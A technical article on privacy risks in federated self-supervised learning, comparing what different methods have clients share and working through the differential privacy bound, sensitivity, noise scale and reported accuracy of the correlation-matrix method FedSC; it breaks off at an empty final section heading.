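# Privacy leakage in federated self-supervised learning: shared representations, encoder updates and data-level differential privacy

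## What clients share and how privacy is measured

Federated learning lets several data holders train one model without pooling their data. Each holder, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which combines the copies. A client may be a hospital with thousands of scans or a phone with a few dozen photographs. Self-supervised learning trains a model on unlabelled records, using a task derived from the data themselves, such as recognising that two crops come from the same photograph. It produces an encoder, a neural network that turns an input into a vector, called the input's representation. A simple classifier can later learn a task from these representations with few labels. Federated self-supervised learning combines the two methods to train on records that are both private and unlabelled.

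Clients keep their records but share numbers computed from them, and those numbers can reveal who or what was in the data. In nearly every method the clients send encoder weights, and in some they also send representations or statistics of representations.

### One round of federated averaging

Most methods build on federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. *FedX* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) divides a round into four steps: each client trains the current shared model on its own data for a few passes, the clients upload their trained weights, the server averages them, and the clients replace their local models with the average. Han and colleagues ran 100 rounds, with ten local passes in each.

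The average gives more weight to clients with more records. Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unsupervised Representation Learning*, write the round as

$$\theta_u = \theta^t - \eta\,\nabla L(D_u,\theta^t), \qquad \theta^{t+1} = \sum_{u} \frac{|D_u|}{\sum_i |D_i|}\,\theta_u$$

where $\theta^t$ stands for the shared weights at the start of round $t$, $D_u$ for the dataset of client $u$, $|D_u|$ for its number of records, $L$ for the training loss, $\nabla L$ for the gradient of that loss and $\eta$ for the step size. If one client has 3,000 records and another 1,000, the server multiplies their weights by 0.75 and 0.25 and adds. The difference $\theta_u - \theta^t$ is the client's encoder update. After a single gradient step the update is just the gradient times $-\eta$, so a server that knows the step size also knows the gradient.

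Averaging works well for ordinary supervised training because the loss is a sum with one term per record, so the weighted average of the clients' losses equals the loss on the pooled data. This equality does not hold for contrastive losses.

### A contrastive loss

Contrastive learning makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of each record, say by cropping and recolouring an image. Training pulls the representations of the two views together and pushes the representations of different records apart. The usual loss is InfoNCE. In the form that Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Representation Learning*, use, its value for one record is

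$$\ell(x) = -\log \frac{\exp(s_+/\tau)}{\exp(s_+/\tau)+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\exp(s_m/\tau)}, \qquad s_+ = f(x)^\top f(x^+), \quad s_m = f(x)^\top f(x_m^-)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, with its output scaled to length one. The input $x$ is one view of a record, and the positive $x^+$ is the other view of the same record. The $M$ negatives $x_1^-,\dots,x_M^-$ come from other records. The similarity between $x$ and $x^+$ is $s_+$, and the similarity between $x$ and $x_m^-$ is $s_m$; both range from −1 to 1. The temperature τ is a small positive number; the smaller it is, the more the loss depends on the most similar negatives. Training minimises the average of $\ell$ over all records. In SimCLR, the best-known method of this kind, the negatives are the other records in the same training batch. A small network called a projector usually sits between the encoder and the loss, and is discarded after training.

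With τ = 0.5 and one negative, if the positive has similarity 0.9 and the negative 0.1, the fraction is 0.83 and the loss is 0.18. If the negative also has similarity 0.9, the fraction drops to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69, and gradient descent will move the negative away. One record's loss therefore depends on which other records are present, which also makes it harder to train the encoder privately.

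### Two clients with one class each

Suppose client A holds 100 photographs of cats and client B holds 100 photographs of cars. Pooled, the 200 photographs form 19,900 pairs, 10,000 of which join a cat to a car. Under federated averaging, A draws its negatives only from its cats and B only from its cars, so neither client's loss or gradient has a term comparing a cat with a car, and averaging the weights afterwards cannot add one. If the encoder gave every cat the same representation as some car, the pooled loss would penalize the overlap, but each client's loss would be the same as if the cats and cars were far apart.

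Averaged weights may still happen to separate cats from cars, since the features that distinguish one cat from another can differ from those that distinguish one car from another. Zhang and colleagues looked at this on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They gave each of five clients two classes and, after 20 rounds, examined the local model of the client with classes 0 and 1. That model scattered images of those two classes over a large part of the representation space, where they were hard to distinguish from images of the other eight classes.

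*FedSC* (Jing, Yu and colleagues, 2024) states that the global contrastive objective does not, in general, equal the weighted sum of the local ones. A related loss has a part that spreads representations out, which *Soft Separation and Distillation* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) splits into a within-client term and a between-client term. Local training optimises only the within-client term. The missing between-client term matters when clients hold different data, but hardly matters when their data are similar, because spreading one client's records then also spreads them relative to everyone else's.

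How much accuracy this loses depends heavily on the clients. *Federated Training of Dual Encoding Models on Small Non-IID Client Datasets* (Vemulapalli, Morningstar and colleagues, 2022) trained encoders on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, split among thousands of clients with dissimilar data. It evaluated them by linear probe, the accuracy of a simple classifier on top of the frozen encoder. Plain averaging with a correlation-based loss reached 28.7% with 8 images per client and 30.7% with 16. When clients first pooled statistics of their representations, the same loss reached 48.1% and 45.9%. Training on the pooled images reached 52.6%.

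Large clients lose less accuracy when their images are not contrasted with those of other clients. Jing and colleagues gave each of ten clients 5,000 images from a single CIFAR-10 class. Plain averaging reached 77.8% accuracy, averaging with cross-client contrast 80.1%, and pooled training 90.2%, so the missing contrast explains only a small part of the gap between plain averaging and pooled training. Shi and colleagues found that a client training alone on a single class still reaches 60% to 62% on CIFAR-10, so an encoder evidently learns a good deal from telling apart images of the same class. Participation also matters. When only four of twenty clients took part in each round on CIFAR-100, Jing and colleagues measured 43.0% without cross-client contrast and 56.6% with it.

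The case for sharing more than weights is strongest for small or intermittently available clients, such as phones. But each record also makes up a larger part of any statistic that a small client sends.

### What clients send besides the encoder

Some methods have clients send nothing beyond model updates. In FedX, each client treats the shared model's representation of a local image as another view of that image, which keeps local training from drifting. In Fang and colleagues' method, the server assigns each client different dimensions of the representation to stretch, so that the clients' representations spread in different directions without clients seeing each other's data. Clients upload the encoder and projector.

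Another family of methods avoids negatives. It follows BYOL, in which a small predictor network, attached to the encoder, learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of the encoder. Zhuang, Gan and colleagues (2021) introduced FedU in *Collaborative Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning from Decentralized Data*, and Zhuang, Wen and Zhang (2022) followed with FedEMA in *Divergence-aware Federated Self-Supervised Learning*. In FedU's algorithm, each client returns both encoder and predictor, though some later accounts, among them *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Federated Unsupervised Visual Recognition* (2026), describe it as uploading encoders only. Jing and colleagues put a typical predictor at about a million weights. They suspect that it reveals about as much as a correlation matrix, because other researchers found that linear predictors in BYOL come to align with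 that matrix. Their comparison does not measure this leak directly.

In *A Mutual Information Perspective on Federated Contrastive Learning* (Louizos, Reisser and Korzhenkov, 2024), the clients jointly train a small classifier that predicts which client a representation came from. Each client learns one vector of this classifier, in effect the centre of its own data, and receives all the other clients' vectors.

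FedCA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, restores the missing contrast most directly. Each client sends the server a representation of every record it holds. The server collects these into a dictionary and sends it to all clients, which use the entries as negatives. Han and colleagues, Louizos and colleagues, and the FedU paper all object to this sharing on privacy grounds.

Some methods share statistics as a compromise. In Vemulapalli and colleagues' DCCO, clients send averages of their representations' entries and of products of those entries. In *Orchestra* (2022), they send the centres of local clusters. In FedSC, they send correlation matrices with added noise. A correlation matrix is the average, over a client's data, of each representation multiplied by its own transpose. For a loss that penalises squared similarities, two clients' matrices are enough to compute the average penalty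 between their records. Shi and colleagues instead replace the weights. Their clients use the local encoder to compute similarities between images in a public dataset, and upload only those similarities.

Methods from 2026 differ in whether clients share vectors of single records. In *Communication-Efficient Federated Learning of Latent Patient Representations from Multi-Institutional EHRs* (Yan, Viswanathan and Liu, 2026), hospitals send only frequencies and a compressed spectral summary of their health records, with no repeated rounds. *GCA* (2026), an anomaly detection method, returns to sharing vectors of single records. Clients send a sample of these vectors but no weights, and the server returns cluster centres. *Sheaf-Based Federated Representation Learning* (2026) lets clients exchange such vectors with their neighbours or, under stricter privacy rules, exchange versions passed through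 a linking map.

| Method and source | Year | What a client sends besides encoder weights | What the item describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedX, Han and colleagues | 2022 | Nothing | – |
| SSD, Fang and colleagues | 2025 | Projector network | The client's data, through training |
| FedU, Zhuang and colleagues | 2021 | Predictor network | The client's data, through training |
| FedEMA, Zhuang and colleagues | 2022 | Predictor network | The client's data, through training |
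| Federated SimCLR, Louizos and colleagues | 2024 | One classifier vector | The client's data as a whole |
| FedCA, Zhang and colleagues | 2020 | A representation of every record | Single records |
| *Orchestra* | 2022 | Cluster centres | Groups of records |
| DCCO, Vemulapalli and colleagues | 2022 | Averages and correlations | The client's data as a whole |
| FedSC, Jing and colleagues | 2024 | Correlation matrix with noise | The client's data as a whole |
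| FLESD, Shi and colleagues | 2021 | Similarity table, in place of weights | Public records |
| *GCA* | 2026 | Sampled representations, in place of weights | Single records |
| *Sheaf-Based Federated Representation Learning* | 2026 | Representations, raw or mapped | Single records |
| Spectral method, Yan and colleagues | 2026 | Frequencies and spectral summary; no encoder network | The client's data as a whole |

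A statistic that describes a whole client can still leak information about a single record. If the client holds only one record, the correlation matrix is that record's representation times its transpose, so anyone with the matrix can recover the representation up to its sign.

### Who sees what, and what they can do with it

The server sees the most, since in every round it receives each client's update separately, along with whatever else the method has clients send. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' messages, can limit what it sees. Vemulapalli and colleagues suggest it for their statistics, which the server only needs to average. It does not help with FedCA, where the server has to pass on every entry.

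A client sees the shared encoder at the start of each round, plus anything else the server sends. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Information Leakage in Federated Contrastive Learning*, study an attacker in this position. It can change its own weights and training data and has some records from the same distribution as the other clients' data, but it cannot alter the server's averaging or watch the others train. These restrictions protect less in a small federation. If there are only two clients, of equal size, either can double the average and subtract its own weights to recover exactly what the other uploaded.

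An outsider receives only the finished encoder, perhaps as a download or as a service that returns representations. The outsider never sees the correlation matrices or intermediate updates, but the encoder still depends on all of them.

Each observer may attempt three kinds of attack, all of which *Sheaf-Based Federated Representation Learning* lists as risks of exchanging raw representations. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data. If the client is an HIV clinic, membership can reveal a patient's diagnosis. Attribute inference determines an undisclosed property of a record, such as a patient's age from the representation of a chest scan. Reconstruction, which many papers call model inversion, recovers all or part of the input itself.

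### Differential privacy

Researchers can measure these harms by running attacks, but a failed attack is little evidence that other attacks will fail. Differential privacy instead limits how much any single unit of data can affect what an observer sees, and this limit holds however the observer analyzes that information.

The definition compares neighbouring datasets, which differ in one protected unit. An example is a hospital's 5,000 scans with and without one particular scan. A randomised procedure $M$ that takes a dataset and releases something is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

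$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Let $S$ be the set of outputs on which a membership attacker answers "yes". If the attacker's false positive rate is 1% and δ is negligible, the definition limits the true positive rate to 2.7% for ε = 1 and 20% for ε = 3, but allows more than 99% for ε = 6. Large values of ε are common in machine learning. An encoder with ε = 6 may well resist every known attack, but the definition alone does not guarantee this.

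The term δ allows for rare failures. A procedure that publishes each record in full with probability 0.01 satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, but it would expose about 50 of the 5,000 scans. So δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

Reaching a chosen ε requires knowing the sensitivity of the released quantity, which is the most it can change between neighbouring datasets. If 1,000 patients have ages between 0 and 100, replacing one of them changes the average age by at most 0.1. Representations may have no such natural range, so clients clip them by scaling any vector longer than a fixed length $R$ down to that length. In *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026), clients clip the vectors of their images and send, for each class, the sum of the vectors and the sum of each vector times its transpose.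 Adding or removing one image changes the first sum by at most $R$ and the second by at most $R^2$. Replacing an image can change them by up to $2R$ and $\sqrt{2}R^2$. The same ε may therefore mean different privacy guarantees in two papers if one defines neighbouring datasets by removal and the other by replacement.

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the released quantity. *Private Federated Learning for High-dimensional Time Series* (2026) applies it to the gradients that clients send, with σ set from ε, δ and the gradient's sensitivity. FedSC uses it to protect the correlation matrices. If σ is five times the sensitivity, one release has ε ≈ 0.98 at δ = 0.00001.

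Training takes many rounds, though, and every release gives away a little more. Composition is the rule for adding up the cost. Jing and colleagues use a variant, Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov proposed in 2017 and in which costs simply add from round to round. Translated back, $T$ releases with sensitivity $W$ satisfy the definition with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{T W^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{W\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

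If the noise stays at five times the sensitivity for 200 rounds, the number used in the experiments, ε grows from 0.98 to 17.6. This is far lower than the 196 obtained by adding up the single-release values of ε, but still much too large for a strong privacy guarantee. Keeping ε at 0.98 over all 200 rounds requires noise about 14 times larger, a factor of √200.

Post-processing does not raise ε. Once a client has added noise to its correlation matrix, the server can average the matrix with others and pass it on, and another client can run any inversion attack on it, without weakening the privacy guarantee. This holds only for computations that do not use the original data again. The noise in the matrix does not protect encoder weights that the same client trains on its raw records and sends with the matrix.

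The privacy guarantee also depends on who adds the noise. If the client adds it before sending anything, the guarantee holds against all three observers. If the server adds it after averaging, the guarantee holds only against fellow clients and outsiders, so the clients have to trust the server.

### One record or a whole client

Differential privacy can protect a single record or everything a client holds. With data-level protection, which FedSC guarantees, neighbouring datasets differ in one record, such as a scan or photograph. With client-level protection, an observer can hardly tell whether a client took part at all.

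Protecting a client's whole dataset can require far more noise than protecting a single record. Suppose a client averages over 5,000 records, with representations clipped to length one. Replacing one record changes the client's correlation matrix by at most $\sqrt{2}/5000$, or about 0.0003. Replacing the whole dataset can change it by $\sqrt{2}$, which requires 5,000 times as much noise if the client adds the noise itself. With many clients, a trusted server or secure aggregation can reduce the noise needed in the overall average, since each client makes up only a small part of it.

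The right unit of protection depends on whose data a client holds. A hospital's records belong to thousands of people, so protecting single records comes close to protecting patients, at least those with one record each. The photographs on a phone all belong to one person, and hiding any one of them does little to hide what they have in common. In a second experiment, on photographs of skin conditions, Vemulapalli and colleagues treated each of 59,770 cases as a separate client holding one to six images of one patient. Client-level protection would cover the whole case, while data-level protection would cover a single photograph.

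## A privacy bound for shared correlation matrices

In FedSC, clients send a correlation matrix along with their encoder weights. The matrix is an average, and each record contributes a limited amount to it, so a client can add noise and calculate how much the noisy version reveals. Jing and colleagues derive a bound on what the noisy matrices reveal. It does not cover the encoder weights, which they expect to leak more.

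### A loss that needs only correlation matrices

FedSC trains with the spectral contrastive loss, which HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, introduced. Where InfoNCE has exponentials, this loss penalises the squared similarity between different records:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[z(x)^\top z(x^+)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z(x)^\top z(x^-))^2\big]$$

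Here $z(x)$ is the encoder's representation of a view $x$, the positive $x^+$ is another view of the same record, and $x^-$ is a view of a record drawn independently. HaoChen and colleagues write the loss with both terms doubled, which does not move its minimum. They treat all possible views as a graph whose edges join views of the same record, and prove that minimising the loss recovers the graph's leading eigenvectors, up to a linear transformation. If the graph has few edges between classes, a linear classifier on the resulting representations has a small error.

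For federated training the useful property is the square. The squared similarity of two vectors equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product of their outer products, $(z^\top z')^2 = \mathrm{Tr}(zz^\top z'z'^\top)$. The two views are independent, so averaging over all pairs replaces each outer product with its average, and Jing and colleagues obtain

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathrm{Tr}\,R^+ + \tfrac12\,\|R\|_F^2$$

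where $R$ is the correlation matrix, the average of $zz^\top$, and $R^+$ is the corresponding average for two views of the same record. The Frobenius norm $\|R\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. InfoNCE has no such form, because an exponential contains every power of the similarity and one matrix supplies only the second.

The pooled matrix is a weighted average of the clients' matrices, $R = \sum_j q_j R_j$, where $q_j$ is client $j$'s share of the records. Expanding the square gives

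$$L(\theta) = \sum_j q_j\Big(-\mathrm{Tr}\,R_j^+ \;+\; \tfrac{q_j}{2}\|R_j\|_F^2 \;+\; \tfrac{1-q_j}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(R_j R_{-j})\Big)$$

with $R_{-j}$ for the weighted average of the other clients' matrices. The terms in the bracket are, in order, contraction (pulling together the views of one record), contrast within the client, and contrast between the client and everyone else.

In the example where one client has photographs of cats and the other has photographs of cars, an encoder that gives all 200 photographs the same unit vector has a pooled loss of −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Moving every car to a perpendicular unit vector lowers the pooled loss to −0.75, and the whole drop comes from the between-client term. Under plain averaging, each client minimises the spectral loss on its own photographs, which is −0.5 before and after the move.

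A client cannot compute $R_{-j}$ by itself. It trains against a fixed copy $\bar R_{-j}$ that it gets from the server:

$$L_j(\theta) = -\,\mathrm{Tr}\,R_j^+ + \tfrac{q_j}{2}\|R_j\|_F^2 + (1-q_j)\,\mathrm{Tr}(R_j \bar R_{-j})$$

The last term no longer has the factor ½. The penalty on a cat–car pair depends on both representations, but the cat client treats the car representation as a constant, so it would compute only half of the gradient. Removing the ½ doubles the term to make up for this. If the copies are exact and current, the weighted average of the clients' gradients equals the gradient of the pooled loss.

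### The order of messages

A round of FedSC has two uploads per client instead of one:

1. The server sends the current encoder to the clients taking part.
2. Each client encodes its records, computes its correlation matrix, adds noise and uploads the result.
3. The server adds up the noisy matrices with weights $q_j$ and sends the sum back.
4. Each client subtracts its own noisy matrix from the sum, rescales what is left to get $\bar R_{-j}$, and trains on $L_j$.
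5. The clients upload their new weights, and the server averages them.

Every client sends a matrix in the first round. In later rounds, only participating clients do, and the server keeps the last matrix from each absent client, so an offline client's data still affects the others' training. Jing and colleagues think this is why their method loses less accuracy than most when few clients take part. With 512-dimensional representations, a matrix has about 260,000 entries, which is small compared with the encoder.

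In their experiments, Jing and colleagues departed from this scheme by replacing $q_j$ in the local loss with a coefficient that fell linearly from 1 to 0.2 over training. When the coefficient is 1, the between-client term vanishes and the client trains as it would under plain averaging. The final value of 0.2 is the correct weight for five equal clients, but it is twice the correct weight for ten and four times the correct weight for twenty.

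### Sensitivity and ε

To compute its matrix, a client draws several views of each record (five in the experiments), encodes them, and clips each representation to length $\sqrt{\mu}$. It averages the outer products over the views and over its $n$ records. It then adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every entry.

The outer product $zz^\top$ has Frobenius norm $\|z\|^2$, which is at most μ after clipping. Averaging over a record's views keeps the norm within μ, however many views there are. After dividing by $n$, each record contributes at most $W = \mu/n$, which Jing and colleagues take as the sensitivity.

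The rest is the Rényi accounting from the previous section. At order α, the $T$ releases together cost $T\alpha W^2/2\sigma^2$, and converting to ordinary differential privacy adds $\ln(1/\delta)/(\alpha-1)$. A large α inflates the first cost and a small α the second. The best compromise gives the formula already stated, here with $W = \mu/n$:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{T\mu^2}{2\sigma^2 n^2} + \frac{\mu\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma n}$$

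The printed proposition omits the $n$. As written, it gives an ε of about nine million in a setting where the correct formula gives 3. The omission is plainly accidental, since the proof keeps $n$ throughout and, according to the discussion after it, ε goes to zero as the local dataset grows.

$T$ is the number of matrices that one client releases, so a client that takes part in a fifth of the rounds can use less noise than one that takes part in all of them. Jing and colleagues adjusted σ by the participation ratio. But when clients are selected at random, some take part more often than average, and if σ is set for the average count, those clients get a weaker privacy guarantee than the stated one.

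### Replacing a record

The derivation bounds one record's contribution to the sum while keeping the divisor at $n$. In effect, it compares a dataset with a copy in which one record contributes a matrix of zeros. Replacing or removing a record does not produce such a copy.

Ferrando, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Private Adaptive Covariance Estimation via Gaussian Graphical Models*, work out the case of replacement. If a record with representation $v$ takes the place of one with representation $u$, the matrix changes by $(vv^\top - uu^\top)/n$, and

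$$\|vv^\top - uu^\top\|_F^2 = \|v\|^4 + \|u\|^4 - 2(u^\top v)^2 \le 2\mu^2$$

The sensitivity is therefore $\sqrt2\,\mu/n$, and two perpendicular vectors of maximum length reach it. *Differentially Private Covariance Revisited* (Dong, Liang and Yi, 2022) uses the same value.

Removing a record has the same worst case if the client then divides by $n-1$. Each remaining record gains weight, and if they all share one direction perpendicular to the removed record, the change is again $\sqrt2\,\mu/n$. A client with 4,999 near-identical cat representations and one misfiled X-ray would come close to this bound. The worst case is an outlier, which is also the easiest kind of record for an attacker to detect.

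Accounting for the larger sensitivity under replacement requires 41% more noise. With δ = 0.01, a client that keeps the noise it chose for ε = 3 under the smaller sensitivity has a guarantee of ε ≈ 4.5 under replacement.

The published experiments seem to have used enough noise for the stated values of ε to hold, or very nearly hold, under replacement, even though the sensitivity in the proof is too small for it. Jing and colleagues list μ, σ and the number of sharing rounds for every setting with full participation. For SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, at ε = 6 and δ = 0.01, they give μ = 2, σ = 0.0018, 10,000 records and 100 releases. For these values, the formula gives ε = 6.0 with sensitivity $\sqrt2\,\mu/n$ and 4.0 with $\mu/n$. Most of the other settings also fit the larger sensitivity better. For one of them, CIFAR-10 at ε = 3 and δ = 0.0001, the formula gives 3.1, slightly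 above the stated value.

### How large the noise is

For a client with $n$ = 5,000 records, $T$ = 200 releases, μ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the sensitivity from the proof is 0.0002. Reaching ε = 3 requires noise with σ ≈ 0.0033, about 16 times the sensitivity. This noise is added to all 512 × 512 entries, so its norm is about 512σ, or 1.7, while the signal's norm is at most 1. Under replacement, σ rises to 0.0046 and the norm of the noise to 2.4.

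This is useless as an estimate of the client's matrix by the usual standard. Dong and colleagues point out that a matrix of zeros already has an error of at most 1, so an estimator with a larger error has no use.

Training requires less accuracy from the matrix. The between-client term scores each representation $z$ by $z^\top \bar R_{-j}\, z$, its average squared similarity to the other clients' records. Dong and colleagues note that a symmetric noise matrix is sufficient for privacy. With symmetric noise, one client's noise shifts the score of a unit vector chosen independently of it by a random amount with standard deviation at most √2σ, about 0.005, whereas the true score lies between 0 and 1.

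However, the encoder trains against the same noisy matrix for a whole round and can drift toward directions in which the noise lowers the penalty. A result that Dong and colleagues use gives roughly $2\sqrt{512}\,\sigma$, or 0.15, for the largest effect in any direction. In some directions the noisy score can be negative, so that similarity to other clients' data lowers the loss. Clients could set the negative eigenvalues to zero without weakening the privacy guarantee, since this is post-processing.

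Averaging over clients also helps, because their independent noises partly cancel. With ten equal clients, the average noise has norm 1.7/√10, or 0.53. Each client trains against the average of the other nine, whose noise has norm 0.56. But averaging may shrink the signal too. If each client's records all point in one direction, perpendicular to every other client's, the average of nine matrices has norm 1/3, and the signal-to-noise ratio is no better than for a single client. Averaging improves the ratio to the extent that clients' representations overlap, and they overlap less when the data is split by class than when it is split at random.

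The number of records per client matters far more, as the same calculation shows for other sizes:

| Records per client | σ for ε = 3 | Norm of one client's noise | Norm after averaging ten clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0016 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| 5,000 | 0.0033 | 1.7 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 84 | 26 |

With 100 records per client, the noise overwhelms the signal even after averaging. Getting back to 0.53 would take 25,000 such clients with 2.5 million records in total, whereas ten large clients need only 50,000 records in total. This is a problem because small clients gain the most from shared matrices and also expose the most when they send them without protection. *Fed-IGTD* (2026), a method for tabular data with the same clip-and-noise step, warns that even a summed matrix can leak information when clients are few or small.

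Some methods, such as *DeepAFL* (2026), have clients upload correlation matrices in the clear and without noise by default, with differential privacy and secure aggregation as possible additions. Secure aggregation would help small clients greatly. Because the server would see only the sum, each client would need to add only a share of the noise, and the noise in the average would depend on the number of records in the whole federation. For 500 clients with 100 records each, that noise would have norm 0.17 instead of 3.7, provided the clients follow the protocol.

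There are also better estimators than the plain Gaussian mechanism, whose error grows as $d/n$ for $n$ records with $d$-dimensional representations. Dong and colleagues use half of the privacy budget for the eigenvalues and half for a noisy matrix from which they keep only the eigenvectors. The error of their method grows as $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, which is smaller once $d$ exceeds roughly $n^{2/3}$. That threshold is 292 for 5,000 records and 22 for 100, so 512 dimensions exceed it in both cases, although the comparison ignores constants and logarithms. The method of Ferrando and colleagues, which measures only the most informative entries, is less promising here. When clients clip whole vectors by length, a single entry has nearly the same sensitivity as the full matrix, so leaving entries out does little to reduce the noise required.

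### Noise and convergence

Jing and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem. It bounds the average squared gradient of the pooled loss during training by several terms that shrink as the rounds go on, plus a remainder of order

$$\frac1V + \max_j\frac{n_j/B-1}{n_j-1} + H^2\sigma^2$$

where $V$ is the number of views, $B$ the batch size, $n_j$ the number of records of client $j$ and $H$ the dimension of the representations. More views and full batches remove the first two terms. The last is the expected squared norm of one client's noise matrix, which is 2.8 in the worked example and about 7,000 for a client with 100 records. Without noise, FedSC can approach a stationary point of the pooled loss. Plain averaging keeps a constant error whatever the batch size, because its clients minimise the wrong sum.

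The noise term is pessimistic because the proof bounds each client's noise separately and ignores the cancellation between clients. With ten equal clients, this cancellation makes the squared norm of the noise about ten times smaller.

It is optimistic in another respect, because the theorem keeps σ fixed as the number of rounds grows. A client that wants to keep ε fixed must raise σ² in proportion to the number of matrices it releases, and the remainder then grows with longer training. The remainder shrinks as $1/n^2$, where n is the number of records per client. The theorem also requires μ to exceed the squared length of every representation, so clipping changes nothing.

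### Accuracy with noise

Jing and colleagues tested FedSC on three image sets split by class. Each of the five SVHN clients held 10,000 images of two digits, each of the ten CIFAR-10 clients held 5,000 images of one class, and each of the twenty CIFAR-100 clients held 2,500 images of five classes. Training ran for 200 rounds with five local passes per round. The figures are linear-probe accuracies in per cent. Plain averaging uses the same spectral loss without shared matrices.

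| Data, clients per round | δ | Plain averaging | FedSC, more noise | FedSC, less noise | FedSC, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 5 of 5 | 0.01 | 90.52 | 90.90 (ε = 3) | 91.32 (ε = 6) | 91.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 of 10 | 0.01 | 77.82 | 79.21 (ε = 3) | 79.42 (ε = 6) | 80.06 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 of 20 | 0.01 | 56.24 | 57.10 (ε = 6) | 57.63 (ε = 12) | 58.35 |
| SVHN, 2 of 5 | 0.01 | 89.89 | 90.00 (ε = 3) | 90.12 (ε = 6) | 91.03 |
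| CIFAR-10, 2 of 10 | 0.01 | 75.36 | 76.97 (ε = 3) | 77.08 (ε = 6) | 77.12 |
| CIFAR-100, 4 of 20 | 0.01 | 42.95 | 54.87 (ε = 6) | 55.76 (ε = 12) | 56.64 |
| SVHN, 2 of 5 | 0.0001 | 89.89 | 89.95 (ε = 3) | 90.12 (ε = 8) | 91.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 10 | 0.0001 | 75.36 | 76.75 (ε = 3) | 77.08 (ε = 8) | 77.12 |
| CIFAR-100, 4 of 20 | 0.0001 | 42.95 | 54.22 (ε = 3) | 54.87 (ε = 8) | 56.64 |

Noise lowers accuracy by at most about two and a half points. With all ten clients participating on CIFAR-10, protection at ε = 3 lowers accuracy from 80.06% to 79.21%, still 1.4 points above plain averaging. That margin is not large relative to the reported variation, ±0.59 for FedSC and ±0.82 for averaging. On SVHN with two clients per round, the advantage at ε = 3 is about a tenth of a point and could easily be chance. The persuasive result is on CIFAR-100 with four clients per round, where FedSC beats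 plain averaging by 13.7 points without noise and by 11.3 points at ε = 3 and δ = 0.0001.

FedCA, whose clients send an unprotected representation of every record, reached 78.22% on CIFAR-10 with full participation, which is lower than FedSC at ε = 3. On SVHN, FedEMA, whose clients share a predictor but no correlation matrix, reached 91.87%, slightly higher than FedSC without noise and a full point higher than FedSC at ε = 3.

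In the noisy runs, clients began sharing matrices only after round 100 or 150, and in some settings only every second round, so each made 50 or 100 releases under full participation. Jing and colleagues justify the delay by arguing that the matrices are unstable and matter less early in training. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both the noise and the smaller number of releases. Unlike the worked example, these runs also used μ between 2 and 5. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 3 and δ = 0.01, σ was 0.01, so one client's noise had norm 5.1, while its signal had norm at most 4.

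The gain in the table may not all come from the matrices, because FedSC also lowers the weight on contrast within each client from 1 to 0.2 over training, while plain averaging keeps it at 1. The published comparison doesn't include a run with the lower weight and no shared matrices, which would separate the two effects. Such a run would be most informative at strong noise levels, where it is unclear how much the matrices still contribute.

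Every client in these tests had at least 2,500 images, so the results support adding noise at hospitals with thousands of scans but provide very little evidence about phones.

### The choice of δ

Most of the results use δ = 0.01, which is far too large for datasets of this size because it allows one record in a hundred to be published outright. *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning* (2014), a survey, requires δ to be smaller than $1/n$, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, recommends a much smaller value than $1/n$. For 5,000 records, $1/n$ is 0.0002. The second set of tests uses δ = 0.0001, which is below $1/n$ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and equal to it for SVHN, so these tests don't follow the guide's advice either.

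Adding Gaussian noise does not publish records at random, and the same noise supports a better guarantee, because each σ satisfies a range of (ε, δ) pairs, with a larger ε for a smaller δ. In the table, for example, the accuracies with partial participation at ε = 6 and δ = 0.01 are identical to those at ε = 8 and δ = 0.0001 on all three datasets, and the values of σ listed for full participation are the same or almost the same.

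In the worked example, σ = 0.0033 gave ε = 3 at δ = 0.01. With the same noise, lowering δ to 0.0001 raises ε to 4.1, and also using the sensitivity for replacement raises it to 6.0. Correcting both δ and the sensitivity doubles ε.

For Gaussian noise, one can calculate the best possible attack directly, and it is weaker than an ε of 6 might suggest. An attacker who knows every record except the target and sees all 200 matrices must distinguish two normal distributions whose means lie 1.22 standard deviations apart. At a false positive rate of 1%, this attacker detects the target at most 14% of the time.

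*How to DP-fy ML* reports that ε is typically below 1 for simple statistics such as a column mean, and is usually relaxed to 10 or less for deep learning. A correlation matrix is a simple statistic, but FedSC releases it repeatedly during training. To reach ε = 1 at δ = 0.0001 under replacement, the client in the example would need σ ≈ 0.018, which would give its noise a norm of 9. Averaging over ten clients would reduce the norm to 2.9, still about three times the largest possible signal.

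## What data-level protection leaves open

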